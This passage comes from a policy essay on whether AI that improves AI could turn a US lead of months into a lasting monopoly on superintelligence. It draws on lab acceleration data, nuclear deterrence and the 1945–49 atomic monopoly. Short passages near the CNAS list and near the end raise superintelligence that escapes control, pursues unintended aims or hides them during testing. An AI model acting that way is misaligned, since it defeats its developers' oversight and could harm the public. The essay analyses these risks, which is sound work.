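The lag stays at six months, but the gap in ability grows twelvefold, from 0.06 to 0.71. When the leader reaches 1, the follower is at 0.29, and research with its AI is about a fifth as productive as research with the leader's. Most of the gap opens very late, with the leader covering the last quarter of the distance in the final month.

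If ability can't rise above 1, the follower reaches that limit in month 24, so the leader's monopoly lasts six months. The follower closes the gap as quickly as the leader opened it.

Progress has to slow down at some point, because if Gan's equation still held above 1, ability would become infinite about five weeks after the leader reached 1. How long a monopoly lasts depends on how far progress continues past superintelligence before it slows, and Gan's scale stops too early to show that.

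Unlike the follower in the table, Gan's does little research and copies a lot. With Gan's values for research and copying, it would be at about 0.35 when the leader finished, so its lag would have shrunk to about five months. If the leader then stayed at the ceiling, the follower would need another nine or ten months to reach it, because it would have less and less left to copy.

### Signs that the loop has begun

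In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent range 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years' worth of progress in one year.

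METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but considered that share very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Comparisons of public models could miss a growing gap because they leave out models that labs haven't released. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.7-fold when it released a model called Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but hasn't released. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown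 calls, research group says*.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any further training. On OpenAI's own code, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and then to about 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. METR calculated in November 2026 that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

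That is weaker evidence of a loop than the Anthropic study. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The acceleration also followed an unusually slow period. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most of the company's gains came from later stages of training. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Zvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI used little test text.

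Faster progress can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models. Human researchers could have produced that speed-up by finding one good idea.

AI agents have been less impressive in tests on research problems. In a public contest, volunteers had cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to cut it further. GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that humans spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement. METR (2026) warns that agents may solve textbook problems well but be unable to improve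 the highly optimized methods that frontier labs use.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts had implied. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic hasn't published equally detailed data. METR claims a doubling only for well-specified tasks and accepts that its index could exaggerate the real improvement.

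Both findings can be correct. AI may speed up the parts of research that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, while remaining unreliable in messier work. Speeding up the easily checked parts is enough to widen the American lead for a while, but superintelligence would also require progress in the messier work.

### What the loop needs to keep going

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would continue to speed up even if a lab gained no more chips or staff. They multiply three numbers:

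- how much more efficient training becomes when research effort grows by 1 per cent;
- how much research effort grows when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- how much models improve when training becomes more efficient.

If the product is greater than 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. If it is smaller, the process gradually fizzles out.

They set the first number to 1, because training efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. The loop therefore sustains itself if the second number exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that is one point better must make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

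Since early 2025, each point gained by Claude models has raised the productivity of Anthropic's engineers by about 9 per cent at most. This estimate is based on the engineers' report that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained about 16 points by then, and a 9 per cent gain compounded 16 times gives a factor of four. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answer was very likely too high, but they also expect each additional point to raise productivity more as models improve.

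The 15 per cent threshold is highly uncertain, and a different estimate of how fast training efficiency grows is enough to change the answer. One cited estimate is that it grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the first number would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, so a 9 per cent gain would be enough.

In October, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain that staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling would reach the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model were at most five points better. METR considers these answers very weak evidence because they come from informal polls and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company equally.

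*Three types of intelligence explosion*, a paper by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) of Forethought, distinguishes an explosion in which AI improves only software, one in which it also improves chip technology, and one in which it builds more chips as well.

The software explosion matters most for a monopoly, because a lab could go through it in its existing data centres. If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Progress accelerates if that doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency again. Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 is on the boundary, where progress continues at a steady percentage rate.

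Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company. An explosion that also needed factories would start more slowly and spread across many countries and industries. China would be much harder to exclude from this second kind, since it has far more electricity than the US and is building its own chip industry.

Some parts of AI development have little room for improvement. If the software that controls the chips uses half of their potential, AI can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which AI quickly exhausts the easy improvements and further gains then depend on progress elsewhere. For example, if two steps in training each take half the compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one of them, the total only halves.

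Such a spurt could double an American lead and then let Chinese labs regain the lost ground when progress slows. But the final limit on progress may be very far off. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each feedback loop could multiply effective compute by at least 10^20 before reaching physical limits. OpenAI doesn't know how low its pretraining loss can go, but it expects small reductions to increase intelligence more as the loss nears its minimum.

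### Can a temporary lead become a lasting one?

Amodei made the best-known argument that AI that improves AI could widen the gap in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 had shaken confidence in the American lead. If China couldn't get millions of chips, he wrote, only the US and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a time. Because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*. Amodei presented this as a possibility and said it was unclear whether such a world would last. His argument depends on China staying short of chips and on AI continuing to improve AI long enough for the shortage to matter.

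By September 2026, Amodei had come to favor slowing down because AI was helping to build better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation, and that this could outrun people's ability to control it. He believes the US could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. But a lab that slows down while AI is accelerating its research gives up more progress each month than it would have a year earlier.

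In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a very fast takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, lasting days or weeks, to leave one project alone in front, and a very slow one to leave several competing. For takeoffs in between, he showed that a short lead could still be decisive. Suppose that takeoff lasts a year and one project starts six months before the next. After nine months, AI begins to do more of the improving than people do, and the project reaches superintelligence three months later. The front-runner then has superintelligence in month 12, while its rival doesn't reach the point where AI takes over most of the work until month 15.

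In this example, as in Gan's table, the gap in ability is large but the lag is unchanged. The rival would still reach superintelligence in month 18. The front-runner keeps its advantage permanently only if it uses those six months to stop the rival or continues to pull away.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued in a 2019 essay that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. If technology advances ten times as fast but know-how takes as long as before to spread, a one-year lead represents ten times as much progress. A lead of ordinary length could then give a project an advantage like the one industrial countries once had over the rest of the world.

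The economist Robin Hanson took the opposite view in a 2008 debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson argued that innovations usually spread to others. Farming and industry both made growth much faster, but neither gave its first adopters control of the world, because others copied their methods and traded with them. Hanson also thought that progress comes mostly from many small improvements by many teams, so no single project could advance faster than everyone else combined.

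The spread of reasoning models supports Hanson, since DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 within about four months. But if Kokotajlo is right, the same delay will put a follower further behind as progress speeds up. In Gan's run, the leader gains 0.06 in the first four months and 0.59 in the last four, so a lab that needed four months to copy each advance would be about ten times as far behind at the end as at the beginning.

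Hanson's examples are also poor guides to a race that takes months. Industrialization took decades to transform even Britain, so its neighbours had time to copy it. For followers to keep up in the same way with AI, copying would have to speed up about as much as research does. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if AI's improvement of AI becomes self-sustaining, developers with only slightly different technical skill could end up with very unequal power.

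### Followers can automate research too

A Chinese lab can start its own loop without an American model. MiniMax says AI writes most of its new code, and one of Z.ai's priorities is to develop models that train themselves. Each could later go through the same stages as the leader, with AI as good as the leader's was at each stage.

Whether the lag stays the same then depends mainly on compute. The next table applies Gan's equation to followers that copy nothing and reach ability 0 six months after the leader. Both sides' chips double every six months, and Gan's square-root rule links chips to research speed.

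| Leader's compute advantage | Follower's ability when the leader reaches 1 | How much later the follower reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 2.4 months |
| 2-fold | 0.29 | 6 months |
| 3.5-fold | 0.20 | 9 months |
| 9-fold | 0.11 | 15 months |

A follower with half the leader's chips keeps a constant lag, because it has as many chips as the leader had six months earlier. With fewer chips than that, it falls further behind in months as well as in ability. If Parrack's 3.5-fold estimate for the leading labs is right, recursive self-improvement would lengthen a six-month lag to about nine months, and copying would shorten it again. If China pooled its chips and got close to the leading American lab, the lag would shrink during the run even without copying.

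Measurements so far don't show whether Chinese labs are speeding up as much as American ones. If American labs began to move 1.9 times as fast in October 2025 and Chinese labs did not, a six-month lag would grow to almost nine months a year later. But UK AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk since 2025, while Epoch's estimate of the lag in general ability rose from three months to four between October and May. Chinese labs have probably sped up somewhat, through their own automation or by using American advances. Part of Anthropic's acceleration, however, is in models it hasn't released, so the full lag may have grown more than these tests show.

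### AI researchers still have to run experiments

Researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. If AI produces ideas faster, more of them may just wait for the same chips.

Suppose researchers spend half of a project's time waiting for experiments. If AI makes them 12 times as fast at everything else, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. The one-half share is made up, but the example shows how Anthropic's staff could feel 12 times as productive while the company's models improve only about twice as fast.

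AIs that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Economists have studied how far additional researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, but their results are inconclusive. METR found, with low confidence, no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

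The need for experiments slows some fields much more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts rapid progress in computer science and mathematics, which rely on reasoning or simulation, and slower progress where experiments are expensive, as in drug development. AI research is in between. Its experiments run on computers, but the most informative ones may need thousands of chips for weeks.

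A shortage of chips for experiments makes US labs less likely to pull far ahead suddenly, but it doesn't help Chinese labs, which have fewer chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, in which only compute limits how fast AI improves. In that scenario, the country with more chips would do research faster. New methods might add to its advantage if they worked best in large training runs, as the most important past ones did.

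### Can rivals copy what AI discovers?

Anthropic behaves as if rivals could use its methods for speeding up AI development if they knew about them. It removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that describing what drives the acceleration could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

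The small training contest also supports this. Its organizer thought that about 70 per cent of the AI models' ideas could in principle be added to the project, although many weren't very original. A change to training code works equally well whether a person or an AI thought of it. Rivals might even think of the less original ideas themselves, since their models have learned from much of the same published research.

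Automation could still make secrets easier to keep. A company that uses AI to do its research needs fewer human researchers, so fewer people know its methods and could take them to a new employer or mention them to friends at other labs. If AI produced thousands of small improvements instead of one large one, a leak of any single method would help a rival very little.

The follower's AI would also help it copy the leader. The AI could read every published clue, guess how the leader's model works and test as many guesses at once as the follower's chips allowed. But copying would have to become extremely fast to prevent a large gap. In Gan's run, a follower would have covered three quarters of the distance when the leader reached the end only if it was no more than a month behind.

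## What a lead of months could be used for

With a six-month lead, US labs could keep a monopoly on superintelligence only if the United States used those months to stop the Chinese labs or get too far ahead for them to catch up. Six months might be enough time for devastating cyberattacks, but probably not to disarm a nuclear-armed country, which would require building large numbers of satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors.

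### From a better model to power over a rival

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough to achieve complete world domination. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* uses a more specific test, which a country meets if it can disable all other countries' nuclear arsenals at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

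Having the best model meets neither definition by itself. The lab first has to make sure it can trust the system. Engineers then have to turn the system's abilities into weapons, cyberattacks or industrial output, and armed forces or companies have to deploy the results. Finally, a government has to decide to use them against a rival. Some of these steps can overlap; for example, a lab could have its AI design weapons while still testing it.

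Safety checks could use up most of a short lead. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner suggests that the leader might have to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to become more confident that its AI is safe. A follower that starts six months behind probably needs eight or nine months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. After a six-month pause, the leader would have two or three months of its lead left.

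Military approval is slow too. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says the US military can take more than a year to certify a vendor and its model. At that speed, Chinese labs would have superintelligence before American forces could use theirs. A government that thought the country's survival was at stake would probably skip much of the process, but its forces would then depend on a system that few people had tested.

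### Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that a short lead could decide a war. He compares the advantage superintelligence would give with the American advantage over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but a coalition with no clear advantage in numbers destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes the result to military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, including guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors.

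He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which is at least ten times the normal speed. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two to three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, like the American lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. A six-month lead would be worth only five years. For it to match the lead over Iraq, weapons would have to improve 40 to 60 times as fast as usual and reach the troops within those six months.

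Aschenbrenner writes that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". If AI improves fast enough, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. The first superintelligences might then shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking them, threaten its leaders with small drone swarms, or develop biological weapons.

Hacking is the most plausible of these uses within six months, because it needs no new factories. A lab could also run thousands of copies of its AI against different targets at once. But a country can repair its networks after an attack and retaliate by other means. To preserve the monopoly, the attacks would have to keep Chinese labs from building superintelligence for years, for instance by sabotaging their training runs.

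### Factories, robots and allies

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, is more cautious. It argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate its rival. The AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and attempts to turn its abilities into power could sometimes fail.

CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

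- faster economic growth and more production;
- influence over the world's information;
- new military capabilities;
- AI that escapes human control or pursues the wrong goals;
- political effects at home and abroad.

The fourth could hurt the leader most, since the leader would be the first to run the dangerous system. CNAS divides the future into phases, including one in which only one country has AGI, but warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart if nobody can tell exactly when AGI has arrived. In that case, neither government would know for certain when a monopoly had begun or how much longer it would last.

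CNAS is writing about human-level AI, and some of the limits it describes might matter less for superintelligence. A system much better than people at engineering could probably find cheaper ways to do many tasks, but it would still need machines and materials to build anything.

The Cipher Brief article goes further and argues that no single AI threshold gives a decisive advantage. It says the country that fields AI across its armed forces fastest may gain more than the one with the best model. China accounted for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, so it might be able to use a slightly weaker model in far more places.

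In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a similar objection to Amodei's warning that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies. A drone needs minerals, components, a factory, trained engineers and someone to move it to the battlefield. The United States could therefore lead in AI models while China led in robotics or manufacturing. Bauschard counts an advantage as strategic only if it works outside benchmarks, defeats the other side's countermeasures and lasts beyond the next model release.

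These objections are strong against the idea that a few months' lead would transform conventional warfare, but weaker when the lead is used for hacking. They also assume that progress stays fairly continuous, as it has so far. If AI improved as suddenly as in Gan's scenario, where the leader covers the last quarter of the distance to superintelligence in one month, there could be something close to a threshold after all.

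A large lead could also provoke a war with China. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought US companies were close to AGI. The more visibly the United States prepared to use its lead, the more reason China would have to act first.

### Could superintelligence disarm a nuclear power?

China has nuclear weapons, which could protect it from a country with much better AI. Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 whether AI could take this ability away. They told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could do so in three ways: destroy all of its opponent's weapons at once, disable the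 networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Sound travels further, but the sea is noisy and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan for a submarine's wake. The other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. An attacker would have to find every submarine, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

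AI would probably help more with finding missile launchers that move by road. The United States already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and AI is good at tasks like finding a known type of truck in a large set of images. But the defender can hide launchers under netting, build decoys or drive faster. Winter-Levy stresses that many of these countermeasures don't require advanced technology, so a country could protect its weapons without matching its rival's AI.

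An attacker would need extraordinary reliability to destroy all of a country's nuclear missiles. If the country has 300 missiles and the attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per missile, at least one would survive about a quarter of the time.

Strategists disagree about whether an attacker would have to destroy an entire arsenal. Glaser summarizes the standard academic view in *The End of MAD*, which is that only the absolute number of surviving weapons matters, because even a few could do unacceptable damage. Many American planners have seen a large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. On their view, AI that could destroy nine tenths of an arsenal would give the United States some additional bargaining power, though a president might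 still not dare to use it.

Missile defence could in principle intercept the surviving missiles. It would have to track perhaps hundreds of them flying at 20 times the speed of sound, tell them apart from decoys and hit them within about 30 minutes. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

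Disabling the launch networks would need the least construction, since AI could do it by hacking. But the attacker couldn't test its malware on the real networks without risking discovery, which could start a war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed orders to be opened if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch its missiles if its leaders were dead.

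### The case that AI could break deterrence

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming attack has been impossible because of its cost, not because of physics. Much of the price of a satellite or missile comes from design, testing and paperwork, which AI could do. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

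A country with such cheap hardware could watch the oceans with a dense network of radar satellites. Other satellites could use lasers to detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down missiles that survived the first attack. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks could reduce an attack's death toll from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to attack.

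Pimpale's missile defence example depends on costs falling further than in the forecast. In the example, the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while an enemy missile costs $1 million. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the enemy could still add cheap decoys.

Timing is a bigger problem for a lead of months, because Pimpale's scenario requires a gap in ability that lasts for years. The United States plans to launch the first of its own new radar satellites in 2028, and Pimpale doesn't expect the full cost savings until the mid-2030s. If Chinese labs stayed six months behind, they would have similar tools for most of the construction period and could use them to protect China's weapons.

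Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could change their conclusion if it gave one side new abilities faster than the other could adapt. A sudden improvement in analysing existing intelligence would be especially dangerous because, unlike thousands of new satellites, it might go unnoticed by the other side. In a partial precedent, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, but it never came close to being able to destroy them all at once.

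Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome these obstacles. He imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones finding and sabotaging nuclear weapons, or a new technology that switches the weapons off remotely. But someone would have to build the drones and get them into position in secret, and a president would have to trust that the AI had found every weapon. Disarming China within six months therefore looks very unlikely unless superintelligence discovers a weakness that needs almost no new hardware to exploit, which nobody can rule out.

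Without disarming China, the United States would have limited means to make it give up superintelligence. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea have a combined economy 1,000 times the size of North Korea's but have had little success changing its behaviour on matters it cares about. A Chinese government that saw superintelligence as necessary for its survival would probably resist just as hard.

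### The atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, just over 49 months later. American forecasts of how long the monopoly would last varied enormously, according to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time until a Soviet bomb |
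|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, government science advisers | Autumn 1944 | 3 or 4 years |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project | Spring 1945 | 20 years |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years |
| Groves again | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if done in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

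Groves knew more about the project than anyone, but his forecasts of how long the Soviets would take to build a bomb were among the worst. He had asked the companies that built the American plants how the Soviets would manage to build their own, and *Industrial Hubris* (Houghton, 2014) describes their answers. A DuPont official told him that Soviet workers had let machinery "pound itself to death" at an ammonia plant. Union Carbide's vice-president thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build one type of uranium plant. In 1948 Groves wrote that even with complete blueprints, the Soviets could not have built a bomb in less than a decade.

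Groves also had a secret reason for confidence. The Americans controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. The shortage slowed the Soviet project considerably, and Soviet prospectors searched Central Asia for more. But few people had looked for uranium before the war, and it turned out to be fairly plentiful.

Gordin thinks Groves identified the right obstacles but underestimated what Stalin would do to overcome them. Stalin could take industrial equipment from occupied Europe and put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population. Forecasts based on what the Soviet economy could do in normal circumstances therefore greatly overestimated how long the bomb would take. A forecast of China's chip production could similarly be too low if Beijing decided to put superintelligence ahead of almost everything else.

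Soviet spies inside the American project supplied important information. When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon, Stalin already knew. The American forecasters did not account for the spying. It is hard to say how much time the spying saved, because Soviet physicists had started their own work in the middle of the war and the industrial work took longest. The Soviets still had to obtain uranium and build factories, and a lab that stole AI methods would still need chips.

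### Why the monopoly brought so little obedience

James Byrnes, who became Truman's secretary of state, hoped that the bomb would make the Soviets more manageable. It didn't have that effect for long, if at all. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes a series of crises that began in 1947 and peaked in June 1948, when the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin even though the United States still had the only atomic bombs.

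One reason is that the United States had so few bombs. In 1946 it had fewer than a dozen of the uranium and plutonium cores that a bomb needs, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), while the military estimated that it needed about 400 bombs. Technical problems also threatened to close part of the reactor site that made the plutonium. When Truman learned in 1947 how small the stockpile was, someone in the room recalled that he "looked grim and gray". The monopoly gave the country much less power than the public imagined.

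The government had also not decided when to use the bombs. The day after the attack on Nagasaki, Truman had ordered that no more be used. According to CrimeReads, Kenneth Royall, the army secretary, later complained that the United States had no official policy on what would justify using atomic bombs, what targets to attack or even who could give the order.

Some Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb. Winter-Levy writes that Truman's government held back because American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and because they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Similar reluctance could stop a future president from using superintelligence against China, especially if the attack would kill many people.

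AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) says, by contrast, that the bomb gave the United States unparalleled international influence during its monopoly. The bomb may well have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, though there is little evidence either way because no attack happened. But deterring an attack is much easier than making a rival abandon a weapon it is determined to build.

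### Gaps in other technology races

Bostrom's book compares when countries acquired several strategic technologies. The gaps between the two Cold War superpowers ranged from less than a month to about five years.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
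| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under a month |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

The length of a lead depends on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet bomb tested in August 1953 got most of its power from fission, and the Soviets didn't test a hydrogen bomb of the more powerful American type until November 1955, three years after the first American test. The first American in space made only a short suborbital flight, while the Soviet Yuri Gagarin had already orbited the Earth.

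The gap of six or seven months between American and Chinese AI labs is well within this range. None of these leads stopped the second country from developing the technology too. However, the table covers only races in which both superpowers were trying hard. A follower can also take much longer, as China did with advanced stealth fighters, which it took decades to develop.

### How far the comparison with the bomb holds

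After Hiroshima, every government knew the most important fact about the atomic bomb, that it was possible, just as other labs learned from o1 that reasoning models worked. Bush and Conant had told the secretary of war in 1944 that a free country couldn't keep the secret for long, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. American AI labs have the same problem, because their thousands of employees can change jobs.

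A lab might be able to hide superintelligence better than a government can hide a nuclear explosion. The United States detected the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, and announced it within four weeks. If a US lab used superintelligence only for its own research, its rivals might not learn for months that superintelligence was possible. But a Chinese lab could hide it in the same way, which would make it harder for the United States to know whether its monopoly had ended.

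The United States spent years building a small arsenal of atomic bombs, but a lab can copy a finished model at once and run as many copies as its chips allow. The first few months of an AI monopoly would therefore be much more useful than the first few months of the atomic monopoly, although a thief could copy the model as easily as the lab could.

Unlike an atomic bomb, superintelligence could help design new weapons, better chips and its own successor, so the leader's advantage might grow during the monopoly. It could also be used with less violence. A president who would never order a nuclear attack might approve a secret cyberattack that killed nobody, so the reluctance that restrained Truman might do less to restrain a country with superintelligence.

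On the other hand, the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union in 1945 without fear of nuclear retaliation, whereas China now has hundreds of nuclear weapons. The Soviets also took another four years to build their first bomb, while a Chinese lab might need only another six months to build superintelligence.

Finally, unlike a bomb, a superintelligence might pursue aims that its developers never intended, and it might be clever enough to hide them during testing. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, alliances and armies irrelevant. A government that rushed to turn a short lead into military power would have less time to find out whether it could control the AI.

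## Blocking the follower or agreeing with it

To keep superintelligence to itself for more than a few months, the United States would have to stop Chinese labs from building it. Tighter controls would probably delay them by months. Sabotage or force might delay them for longer, but would give China a reason to attack American data centres, either in retaliation or pre-emptively. American labs could instead use their lead for safety work, or the two governments could agree to stop racing, which would mean giving up the monopoly.

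### From tighter controls to force

The mildest option is to further restrict Chinese labs' access to what they need, such as chips and know-how. According to Zvi, Amodei supported three bills in Congress that would limit China's access to chips in a second essay on pacing. But in Gan's model, even halving the know-how that reaches the follower adds only about three months to its catch-up time. China has responded to earlier restrictions by renting and smuggling chips, distilling American models and building up its own chip industry, and would probably respond to new ones the same way.

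Sabotage could do more damage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that AI projects are easy targets. Data centres are hard to put underground because they are large and give off a lot of heat, most labs have poor security, and a powerful state could cut off the best hardware for months or years. An attacker could secretly degrade training runs or, at the extreme, damage the data centres.

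To maintain a monopoly, the United States would have to keep sabotaging every capable Chinese lab, because a lab that loses a training run still has its staff, chips and methods. Chinese labs could keep backup copies, train at several sites and hide their most important work. China could also sabotage American labs, whose security is probably too weak to keep out a determined state.

The United States might try to stop the Chinese labs by threatening an attack. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that this would work, because a country that gives in loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose in the attack. It might as well carry on and hope the attack doesn't come.

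The threat may not be believable either. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A smaller strike would leave China able to rebuild and give it a strong reason to retaliate. Threats of force would also add to existing tensions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

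### A bid for monopoly invites sabotage

China could use the same methods to stop the United States. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a superpower would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, because its own survival would be at risk whether the rival kept control of the AI or lost it. Knowing this, each government would hold back from making such an attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

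Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a country instead disables a rival's dangerous AI project before it succeeds, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that the risk of sabotage can therefore deter a country even if it would never find out who was responsible.

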